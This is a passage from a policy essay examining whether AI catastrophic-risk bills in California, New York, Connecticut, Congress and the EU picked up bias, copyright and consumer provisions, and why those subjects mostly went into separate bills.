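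That approach makes the clause test harder to apply, because H.341's central definition covers several subjects and deleting it would disable nearly the whole bill. It makes more sense to remove one kind of system from the definition at a time. If legislators took out the powerful general-purpose models, the rules on decisions about people would remain, which confirms that those rules do not depend on the risk of catastrophe.

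### An omnibus bill in Congress

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, outlined a national AI framework in December 2025 and later published a discussion draft. It comes closer than any of the state bills to the omnibus that Rob Wiblin had asked about after the veto of SB 1047, since it has something for several of the groups such a bill would need:

- **Catastrophic risk.** Large frontier developers would have to adopt protocols for managing it and report to the federal government.
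- **Copyright and likeness.** The draft would declare that training a model on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use, the exception on which AI companies rely. It would also give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and appearance.
- **Bias.** High-risk systems would undergo evaluations for discrimination on the basis of political affiliation.
- **Children and jobs.** Online services would have duties to protect minors, and large companies would report how AI affected employment.

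All of these subjects were in Blackburn's plan from the start, so this too is bundling. Several parts come from separate bills that Blackburn and other senators had already introduced, including the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, so the draft is better described as a collection of existing proposals than as a safety bill that was later expanded.

A conservative senator wrote the bill, so, like the child-safety bills, it does not fit Dean Ball's fear of a left-wing coalition. Its bias rule protects political viewpoints, while Colorado's rule protected race, sex and other characteristics. Supporters of both rules talk about "bias", but a company could comply with one and still violate the other. For example, a screening program that treated Republicans and Democrats equally might still rank disabled applicants lower.

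One motive for combining the subjects applied only in Congress. Blackburn wanted a single national standard to replace some state laws, including those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Sponsors of a bill that overrides state laws on several subjects have a reason to include federal rules on each of them, because otherwise the bill would leave gaps. State sponsors such as Wiener did not have this reason, since a state law on catastrophic risk leaves the state's other laws in place. Federal bills are therefore more likely to be broad, whether or not safety advocates bargain with other groups.

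### The European Union adds models to a product-safety law

The EU AI Act is the best-known law that covers bias, copyright and the most dangerous models together, and we can see when each part was introduced.

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 treated AI much as European law treats machinery or toys. It sorted systems by their use, banning a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and setting requirements for high-risk ones, including hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A provider of a high-risk system would have to manage risks, check its data for bias and show that the product met the requirements before selling it. The proposal had no separate chapter for general-purpose models, whose developers may not know what customers will use them for.

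National governments and the European Parliament added that subject during the negotiations. In December 2022, the governments' joint position extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. ChatGPT's release a week earlier had made the question far more prominent. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models". One duty, which organizations of authors and performers had sought, was to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train generative models.

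The final act, from 2024, has two levels of duties for models:

| | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Those with the most advanced capabilities; the act presumes this above 10^25 training operations |
| Main duties | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | The same duties, plus testing, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and cybersecurity |
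| Closest American text | First draft of Colorado's SB 24-205 | California's SB 53, though with a narrower definition of risk |

The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so more models can qualify. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but must still meet the two duties on copyright and training content.

The model rules count as accretion under the test used for American bills, because they were added after the first draft and deal with a subject the proposal had not covered. But here rules on catastrophic risk were added to a broad law about products and rights, which is the reverse of what the critics predicted.

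This history still gives critics some support. Copyright and systemic risk entered the act in the same negotiations, in rules for the same companies. Once European legislators had decided to regulate the developers of general-purpose models, groups with a grievance against those developers had an obvious place to add a clause. This is the clearest case of such a clause becoming law, and it suggests that the coalition argument describes a real mechanism. It is weaker evidence of what will happen to bills like SB 53, because the European act already protected a long list of interests and covered subjects from toys to border control, so a copyright clause fitted easily.

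The act also bears on the argument that officials will stretch vague words. Its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole", which leaves far more room for interpretation than SB 53's list of weapons, cyberattacks, crimes and loss of control. Yet the code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 named only four risks that every developer of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation goes beyond SB 53's list, but discrimination is not among the four. Developers must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, so the broader definition still has some effect.

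The code put copyright and safety in separate chapters. xAI, the company that sued over Colorado's bias rules, signed only the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk. If other developers also accept safety commitments but object to those on copyright, sponsors who add copyright provisions to a safety bill would lose some industry support.

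## Where the bias, copyright and consumer rules went

In 2024, EU officials advised California legislators on bringing the state's rules into line with the EU's AI Act. Gerard de Graaf, who headed the EU's San Francisco office, visited the legislators who introduced three separate bills: SB 1047, AB 2930 on automated discrimination, and AB 3211 on labeling AI-generated content. According to KQED, he thought the three together would do most of what the European act does. None became law, but California legislators have kept these subjects in separate bills ever since.

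*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the California laws in this table.

| Subject | Bill | Main rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | California AB 2930 (2024) | Developers assess their systems for discrimination | Author withdrew it |
| Automated decisions | California AB 1018 (2025–26) | Organizations tell people about automated decisions and let them appeal | Died without a final Senate vote |
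| Training data | California AB 2013 (2024) | Developers publish information about the data they trained on | Law; in force since January 2026 |
| Copyright | California AB 412 (2025–26) | Developers tell copyright owners who ask whether they used their work | Died in a Senate committee |
| Labeling | California SB 942 (2024) | Developers put hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio | Law; takes effect in stages from 2026 |
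| Digital replicas | California AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024) | Limits on computer-generated copies of performers | Law |
| Companion chatbots | California SB 243 (2025) | Operators make disclosures and follow a protocol for preventing self-harm | Law |
| Firing and discipline | California SB 947 (2026) | Employers may not rely only on an automated system | Law |
| Children online | New York Safe By Design Act (2026) | Platforms restrict contact between adults and children | Passed as part of the state budget |

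### Bauer-Kahan's own bills

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chaired the committee that heard both SB 1047 and SB 53, and she wrote four of the bills in the table, including AB 1836 on digital replicas of dead performers. Her AB 2930 would have made discriminatory AI illegal in housing, finance, insurance and health care, with a fine of $25,000 per violation. She withdrew it when the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment.

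She tried again in 2025 with AB 1018. She was both the bill's author and the chair of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, according to the committee's *AB 1018* (2025). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the Service Employees International Union's California council and TechEquity Action as sponsors and records that Senator Wiener voted for the bill in committee. The union also supported SB 1047 and SB 53. Because it had its own bias bill, it did not need Wiener to put a bias clause in his.

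AB 1018 passed the Assembly 50 to 16. On September 12, 2025, Bauer-Kahan postponed it to 2026 to allow talks with Governor Newsom and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributes the delay partly to technology companies. The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on September 13.

The postponed bill was then narrowed, much as Colorado's law had been. In August 2026, amendments removed the impact assessments and outside audits, and limited most of the disclosure and appeal rights to decisions that went against someone, according to *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), an update from OCBC, an Orange County business group that still opposed the bill. On September 1, the day after the session ended, GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting a Senate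 vote. Alajaji (2026) notes in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* that 2026 was the second year of a two-year session, so the bill cannot carry over again.

Even if AB 1018 had passed, it might have required little of frontier developers. Its last version excluded generative AI systems not intended or advertised for profiling people in important decisions. The bill would not have covered a general chatbot unless its developer marketed it for something like ranking job applicants.

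Bauer-Kahan's copyright bill, AB 412, also became weaker. Brookings' *The problems with California's pending AI copyright legislation* (2025) criticized a version that required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and make reasonable efforts to identify the rest. By June 2026, the bill required a developer to search its training data only when a copyright owner asked, and gave it 30 days to reply, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026). A developer that missed the deadline and did not correct this after a warning could owe the owner $1,000 per day of delay or actual damages, whichever was higher. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 16 in May 2025, but LegiScan's *CA AB412* shows that the Senate Appropriations Committee held it on August 13, 2026.

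Bauer-Kahan had a bias bill and a copyright bill pending while SB 53 was before her committee. The committee amended SB 53 heavily but added no provisions on either subject.

### Chatbots, workers and New York's budget

A list of bills from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also includes SB 243, the companion-chatbot bill. Legislators were dealing with children's suicides in that bill, which helps explain why Wiener could mention the subject at the SB 53 hearing and then set it aside. Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept certain companion chatbots away from minors.

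Unions were the most openly demanding of the safety bills' possible allies. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions asked Newsom to sign nine AI bills in 2026 and said his decision would affect their support if he ran for president. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was among the co-sponsors. Newsom signed seven of the bills and vetoed two. The coalition argument predicts this sort of bargaining, but the unions asked for separate bills, not clauses in a frontier-safety bill.

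Newsom also signed one narrow rule on bias that September. Companies that make software to guide medical decisions must make a reasonable effort to limit any bias they know about or could foresee, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Even a rule closely related to catastrophic risk got its own bill, AB 1864, which he signed the same day. It requires makers of custom genetic material to verify their customers and check what they send out.

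In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored both the RAISE Act and the Safe By Design Act, which requires social media, gaming and messaging platforms to turn off AI companions for minors by default. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White) reports that the governor and legislators attached the Safe By Design Act to the state budget, so they were clearly willing to combine subjects in one bill. Yet they had just rewritten the whole RAISE Act and left children's online safety out of it.

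### Constitutional limits

Many state constitutions restrict a bill to a single subject. If that restriction explained why catastrophic-risk bills leave out bias, copyright and consumer provisions, the bills would pick up those provisions only in states without such a rule.

California's constitution limits every statute to one subject. Illinois and Colorado have similar rules for bills, with exceptions mainly for appropriations. New York's rule covers only private and local bills, so it did not apply to the RAISE Act. Connecticut, Vermont and Congress have no such rule for ordinary bills.

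The evidence only partly fits the idea that single-subject rules keep bills narrow. The broadest American examples, Connecticut's SB 5, Vermont's H.341 and Senator Blackburn's draft, all come from legislatures without a single-subject rule. But the RAISE Act also came from a state where the rule did not apply, and it stayed with catastrophic risk. Legislators in Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois introduced the four bills that combined catastrophic risk with child protection, even though all four states have single-subject rules. Colorado's rule likewise did not keep copyright and content labels out of the first draft of its discrimination law.

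Single-subject rules leave room for a combined bill because a drafter can describe the subject broadly. California's courts ask whether a statute's parts are reasonably germane to one another or to a common purpose. AB 1018 and AB 412 both open as acts "relating to artificial intelligence", and a sponsor could have tried to put bias, copyright and catastrophic-risk provisions in one bill under that title.

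Adding other subjects to a frontier-safety bill in Illinois would have carried some legal risk. In *Johnson v. Edgar* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court struck down an entire law that combined criminal provisions with a fee on fuel, and refused to accept "public safety" as their common subject. A sponsor who adds a distant subject therefore gives opponents a way to attack the whole law. This could discourage a sponsor from adding a rule on mass layoffs, but it is a less convincing reason to leave out a rule that would bind the same developers, such as one on training data.

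### Committees and governors

In California, Bauer-Kahan's committee heard the bills on frontier safety, automated decisions, copyright and chatbots, which would have made combining them unusually easy. Where committees divide these subjects, a technology committee might hesitate to write copyright law or lack the power to do so, but that does not explain why the bills stayed separate in California.

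Her position may have had the opposite effect. A chair with her own bias bill may prefer to keep the subject, and the credit, for that bill. But a committee that handles several related bills can also merge them, as Nebraska's banking committee did when it replaced the text of LB1083 with another senator's chatbot bill.

The threat of a veto gives sponsors a better reason to keep bills separate. Except for spending bills, a California governor has to accept or reject a bill as a whole. Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated automated decisions at work, in the same autumn that he signed SB 53. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", according to HR Dive. If SB 7's rules had been part of SB 53, he might have vetoed the safety rules along with them.

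Separate bills also make it easier for legislators to try again. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7 would have required employers to warn workers in advance that they used automated systems. In 2026 he introduced SB 947. Under that bill, an employer that relies mainly on such a system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the result and must notify the worker afterward (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). Newsom signed SB 947 a year after SB 53 became law, so SB 53 never depended on settling the argument about employers.

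Governors do not seem to determine which subjects go into a bill, though. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored important decisions, yet Wiener did not add rules on them to SB 53. Connecticut is stronger evidence. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto an earlier broad bill, but Duball and White say he and legislators compromised after three years of debate on SB 5, which is also broad. The threat may have weakened the duties, but it did not lead legislators to put them in separate bills.

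### Lobbying

A bill that covers more companies usually has more opponents. The opposition to SB 1047 came mostly from the technology industry. AB 2930 drew objections from the same industry and from nearly 100 companies in many fields, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating company Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer, according to KQED. None of those three trains frontier models, but they objected to AB 2930 because they might use automated systems to make decisions about people. Adding AB 2930's rules to SB 1047 would have led all these companies to oppose SB 1047 too.

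Frontier developers sometimes support bills that cover only catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, even though it requires audits. Sponsors who want to keep that support have a reason to leave other subjects out.

This explains the missing bias rules well, but the missing copyright rules less well. AB 412 would have applied to developers of generative models, many of which already opposed frontier-safety bills, so adding its rules to SB 53 would have created fewer new opponents. Lobbying also doesn't always keep a subject out of the law. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947 on behalf of employers and lost. Connecticut passed SB 5, which put duties on both employers and frontier developers.

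### Copying and the federal threat

Legislators often start from another state's law. Bills that copy California's SB 53 should cover the same subjects and differ mainly in details. New York's rewritten RAISE Act, Illinois's SB3312 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 fit this prediction. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say S. 2630 reproduces California's text.

Copying cannot explain why SB 53 itself was narrow, except to the extent that Wiener drew on SB 1047. Legislators can also add unrelated provisions to the rules they copy. The sponsors in Utah and Nebraska took SB 53's rules and added a child protection plan. Connecticut's frontier provisions use thresholds similar to those in Illinois's SB 315, but are part of a much broader law.

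The threat of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have led sponsors to avoid the subjects federal officials disliked most. In June 2025, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to target such laws. The administration's hostility to Colorado's bias rules gave sponsors a reason to leave bias provisions out of their bills.

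But SB 1047 had no bias rules in 2024, before either threat existed. California's legislators do not seem to have been very worried by the threats later, either. In late September 2026, while AI executives met Trump in Washington to endorse self-regulation, Newsom was deciding on dozens of state AI and privacy bills, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Utah's HB 286 does not fit well either, because the White House opposed it even though it had no bias rules and included protections for children.

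A narrower version of the argument applies better to copyright, which federal law already governs. BSA, a software trade group, argued that federal copyright law preempted AB 412 and that calling the bill a transparency measure did not solve the problem. Adding a similar clause to a safety bill would invite a lawsuit over an unrelated question. Even so, California passed AB 2013, which requires more general disclosures about training data.

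### The role of other bills

None of these six explanations covers every case. Lobbying and the fear of a veto explain the most in California, where both gave Wiener good reasons to avoid a bias rule. California also had separate bills with their own authors and supporters, which Connecticut seems to have lacked. The service employees' union could work on AB 1018, SAG-AFTRA on digital replicas, and parents' groups on chatbots. In Connecticut, Senator Maroney had spent years on one broad AI bill, and adding frontier-model provisions to it was probably simpler than starting another.

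This weakens the coalition argument's third premise, that allies will help only if the same bill includes rules they want. But a separate bill doesn't always keep a subject out of a safety bill, as Nebraska's LB1083 shows, and it can fail, as AB 2930 did. After that failure, supporters of bias rules could have tried to attach them to SB 53, which had a much better chance of passing, but nothing in SB 53's published history shows that they did.

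### Duties that add up

The critics' best reply is that a developer has to comply with every law that applies to it, and may not care whether its duties come from one bill or several. A large frontier developer in California that also offers an image generator and a companion chatbot has to comply with five laws that did not exist at the start of 2024. It has to follow a safety framework under SB 53, publish information about its training data under AB 2013, label its images under SB 942 and have a self-harm protocol under SB 243. SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child safety audits of its chatbot and lets parents sue if a violation harms their child. A sixth new law, SB 947, applies if the developer uses software to help decide whom to fire.

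OCBC objected that AB 1018 would add to a "growing collection" of state and federal requirements. Brookings made a similar objection to AB 412, arguing that if other states passed their own differently worded versions, the total burden on a company that offers models nationally would be "enormous", and hardest on startups.

The problem is real, though counting laws can exaggerate it. AB 2602, for example, matters to a company that hires performers but may be irrelevant to one that only sells a coding assistant. Some of the documentation might also serve more than one law. Still, keeping the subjects apart may have made compliance harder, because separate laws can have different definitions, deadlines and regulators, which a single well-drafted statute could avoid.

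The laws can also build on each other. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 and McNerney's SB 813. AB 1405 creates a state registry and will bar unregistered people from conducting certain AI audits from 2029. SB 813 sets criteria for organizations that will assess the risks of large AI models. The California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session’s final hours* describes this system as voluntary. The two bills would make it easier to bring back compulsory audits, which legislators had cut from SB 53 a year earlier.

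The two laws extend beyond catastrophic risk. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that they cover assessments of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A future bias law could therefore use the same auditors. This comes closer to a slippery slope than anything in SB 53's own drafts, because creating a profession of AI auditors makes later audit requirements easier to enforce. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance feared that California would create its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

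However, making this reply means giving up the critics' original prediction that a bill about catastrophe would pick up other causes on its way through the legislature. If those causes become law through separate bills, the catastrophe bill did not need to include them. Legislators also voted on each bill separately, and could reject AB 1018 and AB 412 without rejecting SB 53.

The reply also depends on a different causal claim, that a frontier-safety law increases the total by making the other laws more likely to pass. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed AB 2013, SB 942 and both digital-replica bills, so the total grew that year without a frontier-safety law. SB 53 may have made some later bills easier to pass, most plausibly the auditing laws. But a company worried about the total would have gained little by defeating SB 53 alone. It would have avoided the safety framework and the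 incident reports, but it would still have had to describe its training data, label its images and write a self-harm protocol for its chatbot.
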